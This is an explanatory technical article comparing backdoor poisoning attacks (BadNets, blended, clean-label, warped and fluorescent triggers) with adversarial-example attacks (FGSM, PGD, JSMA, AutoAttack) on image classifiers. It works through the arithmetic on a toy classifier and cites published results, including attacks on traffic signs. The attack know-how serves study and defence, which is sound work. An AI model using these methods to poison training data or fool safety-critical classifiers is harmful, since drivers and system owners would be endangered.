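# Backdoor attacks and adversarial-example attacks (FGSM, PGD, JSMA) compared on the same classifiers, and what the comparison means for defence

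## What a backdoor attack and an evasion attack each require

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a person's name or a type of road sign. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers have studied two main ways of attacking classifiers to make them give wrong answers. In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the classifier during training so that a pattern they choose (the trigger) later switches its output to a label they want (the target class). The classifier behaves normally when the trigger is absent. In an evasion attack, or adversarial-example attack, the attacker alters the input picture and leaves the classifier unchanged. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. FGSM, PGD and JSMA are evasion attacks that compute the alteration in different ways.

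The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) dates effective evasion attacks on neural networks to 2013 and the first backdoor attack to 2017. The same network architecture, trained on the same set of pictures, can be vulnerable to both. A defender with limited time and money therefore needs to know whether one defence works against both attacks and, if not, which attack to address first.

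### A classifier and its two gradients

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the backdoor attack, write a classifier as a function F_θ. It turns an image x, laid out as a long list of pixel values, into a list of probabilities, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, often millions of numbers. Training is the search for weights that work, and it needs a loss function L, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it does not. With cross-entropy, a common choice, a network that gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a stop sign has a loss of about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.30. Training looks for the weights with the smallest total loss over all the examples:

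θ* = arg min_θ Σ L(F_θ(x_i), y_i)

A gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises for a small increase in each of a set of numbers. During training those numbers are the weights. The training program computes ∇_θ L and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this many thousands of times. But the loss also depends on the pixels. Anyone who has a copy of the network can hold the weights fixed, compute ∇_x L, the gradient with respect to the input, and move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, points out that computing this gradient takes little computation with backpropagation, the same layer-by-layer calculation that training uses for the weights.

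A backdoor attacker does not need ∇_x L, because ordinary training on the poisoned data installs the backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) splits the loss of a poisoned training run into two sums, one over the clean examples and one over the attacker's. An honest trainer minimises both without knowing that the second exists.

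### One stop sign, attacked both ways

Gu and colleagues tested their attack on a network that finds road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They used 8,612 pictures of US signs. To some of the stop signs they added a trigger the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), relabelled those pictures "speed limit", and trained on the mixture. A network trained only on clean pictures classified 90.0% of clean pictures correctly on average. The three backdoored networks, one for each trigger, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean pictures, and they labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limits. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

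The averages slightly understate the backdoor's effect on unmodified signs. The network with the bomb trigger was 76.3% accurate on unmodified speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, so a customer who checked the accuracy of each class would have had reason to be suspicious.

The same year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a stop sign without tampering with the classifier or its training data. Their classifier distinguished 17 US signs with 91% accuracy. They photographed the sign at different distances and angles, artificially varied the brightness and cropping, and used their full access to the weights to search for one pattern that would make the classifier read all of these views as "Speed Limit 45". A mask confined the pattern to a few patches that resemble graffiti,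 and an extra term in the calculation penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They printed the patches in black and white, cut them out and stuck them on the sign. From 15 fixed combinations of distance and angle, the classifier returned "Speed Limit 45" every time. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. These figures depend on the researchers cropping the sign out of each picture by hand; with partly random cropping, the classifier returned "Speed Limit 45" about 70% of the time.

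In both attacks, stickers on a stop sign make a classifier report a speed limit, and a passer-by could hardly tell which attack it was. Gu and colleagues could have used almost any small picture as their backdoor trigger, and they argue that this freedom could make a trigger less noticeable than an adversarial sticker. The shapes in the evasion attack were optimised against one particular network. A trigger also has much less effect on a network that hasn't been trained to respond to it. The yellow square lowered the honest network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the accuracy of a backdoored version trained to give random wrong labels fell to 1.3%.

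### The two threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can access, what they know and what they want. The table lists the usual assumptions for each attack.

| | Backdoor attack | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the pipeline reached | Data collection, training or the supply of the model; later the input as well | The input at test time |
| Knowledge needed | For poisoned data, the task and a way into the dataset; the final weights do not exist yet | White-box: weights and gradients. Black-box: the classifier's answers, or a similar network to practise on |
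| What the attacker alters | Training examples, training procedure or weights; later the input, by adding the trigger | The input, or the physical object in front of the camera |
| Work per attacked input | Adding the same trigger again | Usually a fresh computation for each image |
| One pattern for all inputs? | Yes, and the attacker chooses it | Usually not; universal perturbations are the exception |
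| What the victim could notice | Strange images or labels, if the victim holds the training data; a visible trigger; seldom a fall in average accuracy | No change in the classifier; perhaps a visible alteration, or a burst of similar queries |

Universal perturbations make evasion attacks more like backdoor attacks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, barely visible pattern can make an unmodified network misclassify most natural images, and that the same pattern carries over to other networks. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, therefore call a universal patch a "ghost" backdoor, but they note two differences from a backdoor trigger. The attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like, since it depends on the model, and its success rate is usually much lower than a trigger's, especially when the attacker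 wants one specific label.

The main difference between the two threat models is that a backdoor attacker has to act twice, first planting the backdoor before deployment and then presenting the trigger to the finished system. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In *FIGhost*, a recent traffic-sign attack from Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), the attacker trains a corrupted sign-recognition model, uploads it to an open-source platform and needs a victim to adopt it. The attacker also visits the sign in advance to paint a small heart on it in fluorescent ink, which is invisible under normal light, and later uses an ultraviolet lamp to make the heart glow from a distance. The lamp solves a problem with earlier physical triggers such as stickers, which affect every passing car until somebody removes them.

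An evasion attack in the street also takes preparation. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) lists four steps: computing the perturbation, manufacturing the sticker or other medium, capturing the image, and the attack itself. None of these steps involves the victim's training pipeline, so the attacker can start after the system is on sale.

Because a backdoor attacker must act twice, a defender has more places to intervene. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by stage. Against backdoors they list ways to filter the data before training, train safely on poisoned data, inspect or repair the finished model, and screen inputs in use. Against evasion they list robust architectures, special training and input screening, but not inspection of the finished model. An evasion attacker leaves nothing in the weights to find, which would explain the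 gap. The backdoor attacker's second act may also take very little effort. Gao and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that takes anyone in black-framed glasses for an administrator.

### Three routes to a backdoor

How much a victim can check depends on how the backdoor got in.

With poisoned data, the attacker slips altered examples into a dataset and the victim trains on it as usual. Datasets built from volunteer contributions or web pages are exposed to this. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the labels, as with the stop signs marked "speed limit", and a person looking through the images might notice the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct, which suits an attacker who can submit images but doesn't control their labels. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. Because the victim has the dataset, they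 can search it for poisoned examples before training.

In the outsourced training that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer sends an architecture and a training set to a company and gets weights back. The customer accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. Within those limits, a dishonest company can do anything, including adding examples, changing labels, adjusting the learning rate and setting weights by hand. Guo and colleagues call this full control, whereas someone who only contributes data has partial control. They observe that under full control the defender can act only at test time. A clean validation set is little help in detecting the backdoor, because clean examples don't activate it.

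The third route is a tampered pretrained model. Many developers download a network that someone else has trained and briefly retrain it for their own task. An attacker can take a popular, harmless network, retrain it with poisoned data and publish the result, as Gao and colleagues describe. The attacker controls the original training completely but not what the victim does next, so the backdoor has to survive the victim's retraining.

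Gao and colleagues list other ways to plant a backdoor, including tampered machine-learning software, training shared between many parties, and changes to the weights after deployment. Filtering training data does not protect someone who bought or downloaded the model.

### White-box and black-box evasion

An evasion attack depends most on the attacker's access to the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, and can compute the gradient ∇_x L directly. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a test against the worst case. Eykholt and colleagues say an attacker might come close to this knowledge by reverse-engineering a vehicle.

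A black-box attacker can work without the classifier's weights in two ways. The first is to query the classifier with many slightly different images and infer from its outputs which changes help. This is easier if the system returns confidence scores, but it can work with labels alone, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The second is transfer, in which the attacker makes a white-box attack on a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the real one. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Work on traffic signs still tends to start with full access to the classifier. For example, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents an attack designed for a white-box setting and relies on transfer to extend it to systems the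 attacker cannot inspect.

Attacks built on a substitute network can fail against the real target. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute network, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, an attack worked every time against certain functions of the commercial systems.

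The labels "white-box" and "black-box" fit backdoor attackers badly. An attacker who trains the model for the victim has more than white-box access, because they set the weights, while one who poisons a public dataset may have no model to query. Backdoor attackers are better classified by how much of the training they control.

### How researchers measure the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. For example, if a test set has 1,000 sign photographs, 200 of which show speed limit signs, and the classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%.

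Robust accuracy is the share of test images a classifier still labels correctly under a given evasion attack and perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of the change. For example, if the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale and the classifier still labels 420 of the 1,000 images correctly, its robust accuracy is 42% for that attack and budget. A stronger attack or a larger ε could lower this figure, so it means little without the attack and ε used.

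Attack success rate has a different denominator for each attack. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered images from classes other than the target that the classifier assigns the target label. If the target is "speed limit" and the classifier gives that label to 400 of 800 triggered images of other signs, the rate is 50%. Guo and colleagues rightly exclude the target class, since adding 200 speed-limit signs that the classifier labels correctly anyway would raise the rate for the same backdoor to 60%.

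For evasion, the success rate is the share of attacked images whose label changes as the attacker wants. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which keeps its ordinary mistakes out of the attacker's score. In the example, the classifier labelled 950 images correctly before the attack and still labelled 420 of them correctly afterwards. An attacker who wants any wrong label therefore succeeded on 530 of 950, or about 56%. A targeted attacker, who wants one particular wrong label, can count only the images that received it.

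The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, so altering 500 in a training set of 50,000 gives a rate of 1%. Guo and colleagues also define a rate within each class. If all 500 belong to a class of 5,000, the rate for that class is 10%, and someone inspecting that class is much more likely to find them.

A 95% success rate for a backdoor attack is hard to compare with a 95% success rate for an evasion attack, because the two are measured under different conditions. The evasion rate depends on ε and the attacker's level of access, while the backdoor rate depends on the trigger, the poisoning rate and the attacker's degree of control over training. A backdoor attacker also has to keep clean accuracy high, or the victim may reject the model, whereas an evasion attack does not change clean accuracy.

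## How FGSM, PGD, JSMA and a trigger change the same small classifier

A classifier with four pixels and no hidden layers is small enough to attack by hand. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds the results and a constant (the bias) to get a score. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

Give the classifier the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and a bias of −0.5, and show it the image x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0), which belongs to class A. The score is

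s = 2(0.6) − 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) + 0(0) − 0.5 = 0.7

so the classifier gets it right. An attacker who wants the answer "class B" has to bring the score below zero. The fourth pixel is no use for this, because its weight is zero. It was dark in every training image, and training left its weight where it started.

FGSM and PGD work from the loss, so the score has to become a probability. The standard formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives class A a probability of 0.67 here and a cross-entropy loss of 0.40. The gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels is

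∇_x L = (p − 1) · w = (−0.66, 0.33, −0.17, 0)

Darkening pixels 1 and 3 or brightening pixel 2 raises the loss. FGSM, PGD and JSMA differ in how much they change each pixel and how often they recompute the direction of the change.

### FGSM: one step of fixed size

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) discards the sizes of the gradient's entries and keeps their signs. It moves every pixel by the whole budget ε in the direction that raises the loss:

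x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

In the example the signs are (−1, +1, −1, 0). Each pixel lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the total drop is (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)ε = 3.5ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, and any larger ε flips the label. At ε = 0.25 the image becomes (0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0) and the score falls to −0.175.

FGSM moves pixel 3 as far as pixel 1, even though pixel 3's weight is only a quarter of the size, because the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel (the max norm, or L∞ norm). Changing pixel 3 less would not let the attacker change pixel 1 more. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that FGSM is exact for a linear two-class model, meaning that no other change within the same budget does more damage.

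A change of 0.2 per pixel is easy to see. Real images have many more pixels, and according to the same paper, the possible change in the score grows with their number. If n pixels have weights of average size m, FGSM changes the score by εmn. With 784 pixels and the same average weight as in the example, an ε of about 0.001 would reduce a score of 0.7 to zero. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes tend to cancel out.

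The paper's 2014 experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, an undefended neural network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read the altered images.

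FGSM also has a targeted form, in which the attacker computes the loss for the label they want and steps in the direction that lowers it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which presents FGSM in this form, stresses that it was designed to be fast. FGSM does not search for the smallest change that works.

### PGD: many small steps inside the same budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update:

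x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇_x L at x^(t)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, projection returns it to the edge of the permitted range. The attacker usually starts from a random point within that range and can run the procedure several times from different starting points, keeping the best result.

This example uses ε = 0.25 and α = 0.1, and starts at the original image to keep the arithmetic simple. The first step gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and a score of 0.35. The second gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) and a score of 0. The third would give (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0), which exceeds the budget, so projection moves the image back to (0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0), with a score of −0.175. FGSM produced the same image in one step. A linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every PGD step moves towards the same corner of the permitted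 region and, given enough steps, PGD always reaches it. A random start could leave pixel 4 at a different value, but this wouldn't affect the score because the pixel's weight is zero.

The two attacks give different results when the classifier is nonlinear. Suppose the score has an extra term, 5(x₁ − 0.6)², where x₁ is the first pixel. At the original image, this term and its slope are both zero, so the score is still 0.7 and FGSM uses the same gradient as before. With a budget of 0.4, FGSM changes the image to (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0). The linear part of the score drops to −0.7, but the new term adds 0.8, so the total is 0.1 and the image stays in class A.

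PGD with steps of 0.1 avoids this. After two steps pixel 1 is at 0.4, where the score is at its minimum with respect to that pixel, so the slope is zero. PGD then changes only the other two pixels. After four steps the image is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), with a score of −0.1, which puts it in class B. FGSM cannot move the image into class B at any ε. The lowest score it reaches is about 0.09, at ε = 0.35, and a larger step overshoots further.

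Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on networks that they had trained on adversarial examples to resist evasion, a method called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network scored 95.6% against FGSM and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

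FGSM was strong enough against a network without a defence. It cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could lower it only a little further. They note that when the budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images, as they do on the four-pixel classifier. FGSM is most misleading with large budgets and with networks whose training has curved the loss near the clean images. The networks they trained against FGSM with a large budget had no resistance to PGD.

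A related failure is gradient masking, in which the gradient at the clean image no longer points towards the nearby adversarial examples, although they still exist. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that gradient masking made some networks trained on FGSM examples more resistant to white-box attacks than to black-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows more. Researchers responded by adding a random step to FGSM, and PGD's random start has a similar purpose.

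Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same. The team therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. This conjecture assumes that the search works properly, and later tests found many defended networks on which an ordinary PGD search had not.

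### JSMA: a few pixels, changed a lot

FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel slightly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes as few pixels as it can but may change each by any amount. JSMA uses the derivatives of the network's outputs, not of its loss. These derivatives form the Jacobian, a table with one entry for each pair of output class and input pixel. The entry ∂F_j/∂x_i is the rate at which the output for class j rises as pixel i gets brighter.

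The attacker then gives every pixel a saliency, which is a measure of how useful it would be to brighten that pixel if the aim is the target class t:

S(i) = 0 if ∂F_t/∂x_i < 0 or Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i > 0

S(i) = ∂F_t/∂x_i · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i| otherwise

The first line excludes pixels that would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes, and the second line ranks the rest. The attacker changes the pixel with the highest saliency, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the network outputs the target label or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. To choose the best pixels to darken, the attacker uses a second map with the signs reversed.

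In the four-pixel classifier, let the output for class A be the score and the output for class B its negative. For an attacker who wants class B, the darkening map gives pixel 1 a saliency of 2 × 2 = 4, pixel 3 a saliency of 0.25, and the other two zero. Lowering pixel 1 from 0.6 to anything below 0.25 flips the label, and lowering it to 0 gives a score of −0.5. The brightening map selects pixel 2, and raising it from 0.2 to 1 also flips the label, with a score of −0.1. These changes are large in the max norm, and an ε of 0.25 would rule out both. JSMA instead limits the number of altered pixels, and each attack alters only one.

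A single pixel seldom meets both conditions in a real network, so Papernot and colleagues had their program search for pairs. One pixel might raise the target output strongly but also raise the others slightly, and a second pixel can compensate for that. They attacked an MNIST classifier by setting each chosen pixel to full brightness, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. They tried to get each of 30,000 digits classified as each of the nine wrong labels, and 97.10% of these 270,000 attempts succeeded. The successful images differed from the originals in 4.02% of their pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead worked only 64.7% of the time. When the changes stayed below 14.29% of the pixels, people still named about 90% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits.

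JSMA took less than a second per digit, and Papernot and colleagues called the computation modest, but both parts of it grow quickly with image size and number of classes. A digit of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs to compare. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, has more than 11 billion. With ordinary backpropagation, the Jacobian also takes one gradient per class in every round, whereas FGSM needs one gradient in total. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) says that researchers have largely overlooked the sometimes substantial computation needed for attacks that use the full Jacobian, including JSMA.

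### BadNets poisoning: a new weight instead of a new image

A BadNets attacker changes the classifier's weights through the training data. As with the stop signs, the attacker copies some randomly chosen training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, labels them with the target class, adds them to the training set and trains as usual.

Lighting pixel 4 of the honest four-pixel classifier does nothing: the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 1) still has a score of 0.7. To make that pixel a trigger for class B, the attacker adds copies of class A images with pixel 4 lit and the label changed to B. During training, each example pushes on each weight in proportion to

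∂L/∂w_i = (p − y) · x_i

where p is the predicted probability of class A, and y is 1 for an image labelled A and 0 for one labelled B. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction. Clean images have a dark fourth pixel, so they exert no push on w₄ whatever their label. The poisoned copy has p = 0.67, y = 0 and x₄ = 1. Its gradient for w₄ is therefore 0.67, and every pass over it drives that weight further below zero.

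The poisoned copy also changes the other weights, lowering w₁, for example, with a gradient of 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40. The clean class A images raise w₁ again, but nothing counteracts the change to w₄. Suppose training stops when w₄ has reached −3 and the other weights are back at their old values (in practice, they would only be close). The clean image still scores 0.7, so a clean validation set shows nothing unusual. With pixel 4 lit, the score is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, and the classifier gives class B a probability of 0.91.

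The trigger also works on every image. The highest score this classifier can produce with pixel 4 dark is 2, so lighting the pixel moves any class A image into class B.

Poisoning also makes the classifier easier to evade. The absolute values of the weights now add up to 6.5 instead of 3.5, so FGSM needs a budget of only 0.7/6.5, or about 0.11. The signs of the loss gradient are now (−1, +1, −1, +1), and because the last is positive, FGSM slightly brightens the trigger pixel, pixel 4. JSMA would choose the same pixel to brighten first, since pixel 4 has a saliency of 9 and pixel 2 has a saliency of 1. The table gives the score of the same image under each attack.

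| Change to the image | Honest classifier (w₄ = 0) | Poisoned classifier (w₄ = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 (class A) | 0.7 (class A) |
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 0.15 | 0.175 (class A) | −0.275 (class B) |
| JSMA-like: pixel 1 turned off | −0.5 (class B) | −0.5 (class B) |
| Trigger: pixel 4 fully lit | 0.7 (class A) | −2.3 (class B) |

Some methods of detecting backdoors exploit this gradient towards the trigger. But a deep network doesn't necessarily have such a gradient at every clean image. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present, and a small step away from a clean image might leave such neurons inactive.

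One experiment in *BadNets* closely resembles the four-pixel example. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an MNIST digit. Gu and colleagues first checked that this corner was dark in all the clean images, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images, and the networks failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. Another network, trained to add one to any digit with the trigger, did so more than 99% of the time. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network trained only on clean images.

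The attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, and raising that share increased both the trigger's success and the error rate on clean digits. In some cases Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size or batch size to get training to converge, which only an attacker who controls the training can do.

### Blended, clean-label and warped triggers

A person can easily spot a bright patch or a wrong label, and later attackers found ways to do without each.

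Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed the trigger into the whole image as a faint overlay. If k is the trigger pattern, the poisoned image is

αk + (1 − α)x

with α between 0 and 1. The attacker can use a small α in the training set, where somebody may look at the images, and a large one when using the backdoor. This works because a weight that training has adjusted to a faint trigger reacts more strongly to a bright one. In the poisoned four-pixel classifier, lighting pixel 4 to 0.2 takes 0.6 off the score, and lighting it fully takes off 3.

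Chen and colleagues tested a face-recognition network with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They blended a pair of purple sunglasses into 57 images with α = 0.2 and labelled them all as the target person. The network then identified faces wearing the sunglasses at full strength as that person more than 90% of the time. They also blended patterns over the whole image, and 115 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 80%. The 57 sunglasses images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would make up roughly 10% of the target person's class, because the dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average.

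In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that a reviewer can easily find poisoned images that are mislabelled. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images with the BadNets method, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and sorted the whole training set by that classifier's loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels were plainly wrong.

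Clean-label poisoning leaves no such labels to find. Its simplest form, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The weight formula above explains why. Suppose we light the fourth pixel of the class B image (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0), which scores −1.2 on the unpoisoned classifier, and leave its label as B. The classifier already gives class A a probability of only 0.23, so the push on w₄ is 0.23, about a third of the push from the mislabelled copy. The push shrinks further as the classifier grows more confident about class B, so a network that can already recognise a bird from its shape learns little from the trigger.

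Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images hard to recognise, and one of their two methods was PGD. They took a bird picture, used PGD to alter it within a small budget so that a separate network had trouble classifying it, added the trigger and left the label as "bird". In the small example, an FGSM or PGD change of 0.3 turns the class B image into (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0) with a score of −0.15, and the push on w₄ doubles to 0.46. Real images have enough pixels for the change to be subtle, unlike this four-pixel example. An attacker can thus use an evasion algorithm to plant a backdoor, so evasion and backdoor attacks are not always alternatives.

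They also made the trigger more practical by lowering its contrast and repeating it in all four corners. Training programs often crop and flip images at random, which could cut off a trigger placed in only one corner.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp as its trigger, shifting the image's existing pixels without adding anything. To make the warp, Nguyen and Tran draw random shifts for a coarse 4 by 4 grid of points and smooth them over the whole image. They then use the same warp for every triggered image. Networks trained with only clean and warped images tended to learn tiny pixel-level traces of the warping procedure instead of the warp itself, and an existing detection method could then find the backdoor. To correct this, Nguyen and Tran added training images with other random warps and kept their correct labels. In their experiments, 10% of the images had the trigger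 warp and 20% had other warps.

The warp trigger had a success rate between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets of digits, objects, traffic signs and faces. In a test with human inspectors, people misjudged 28% of the images with the warp trigger, and less than 8% for each of four older triggers. However, Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker has total control over training, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

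### How strong the baselines are by current standards

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of defences against evasion, most of them tested with PGD or a weaker attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested 49 of the defended models with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

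The loss function is one reason for such gaps, as the four-pixel classifier can show. Multiplying all its original weights and its bias by 100 changes no image's label, so FGSM with ε slightly above 0.2 should still flip the example. But the example's score is now 70, and the probability of class A is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient (p − 1) · w is then zero for every pixel, so neither FGSM nor PGD changes the image. The classifier looks robust, although the scaling has done nothing to protect it.

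Croce and Hein found real models with this defect. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against an improved PGD that used the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% when they changed the loss. Their replacement loss divides the gap between the correct class's raw output and the highest of the others by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by 100 doesn't change this ratio.

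They also address a second weakness of PGD, its fixed step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. It halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when progress has stalled, then resumes from the best point so far. The new loss lowered robust accuracy more than the automatic steps did. Averaged over the models they compared, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

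AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD, run with both losses, with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it, and on the MNIST models it was the strongest of the four. Adversarial training held up comparatively well. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while some newer defences with much higher reported figures dropped below it.

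Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, adopted it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure for it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack and says it is much more effective than FGSM, especially on models trained to be robust. The two standards overlap, since two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of PGD.

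FGSM is now mainly a quick check. If it breaks a model, the model is weak, but a model that withstands it may still be highly vulnerable to PGD. JSMA is hard to use because it requires so much computation. It needs the full Jacobian, as does the original form of FAB, which Croce and Hein found too computationally demanding for datasets with 100 or 1,000 classes. AutoAttack does not directly replace JSMA, because Croce and Hein's tests limit either the largest change to any pixel or the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, and a sticker-like attack on a few pixels can exceed both limits.

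A study that compares a backdoor with FGSM alone therefore understates what evasion attacks can do. The gap is small for an undefended network and a large perturbation budget, where FGSM may already succeed on more than 90% of images, but it can be very large for a defended network. Testing only the original BadNets patch, which has a visible trigger and wrong labels, can bias the comparison the other way, because blended, clean-label and warped backdoors are harder to detect.

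## Theory that puts both attacks in one framework

A targeted PGD attack changes pixels to lower the classifier's loss on the label the attacker wants. BadNets poisoning changes weights to lower the same loss on images with the trigger. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, combined the two searches into one problem:

min_{θ within δ of θ₀} average_{x₀ in T} [ min_{x within ε of x₀} L(F_θ(x), t) ]

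θ₀ is the clean weights, T is the set of images the attacker wants misclassified, and t is the wrong label, which can differ from image to image. The inner minimisation is an evasion attack with perturbation budget ε, and the outer one searches for weights that make this attack easier. The limit δ restricts the effect on other images by capping the average change in the classifier's outputs on a reference set outside T. Pang and colleagues use "fidelity" for keeping the image close to the original and "specificity" for limiting the effect on other images.

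Several known attacks are special cases of this problem.

| Attack | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Unchanged (δ = 0) | A change computed for one image |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Changed | Unchanged (ε = 0) |
| Backdoor | Changed | One pattern for all images, one target class |
| Universal perturbation | Unchanged (δ = 0) | One pattern for all images |

In the second row, the attacker makes the classifier mislabel particular unmodified images. The last row combines the restrictions of the first and third.

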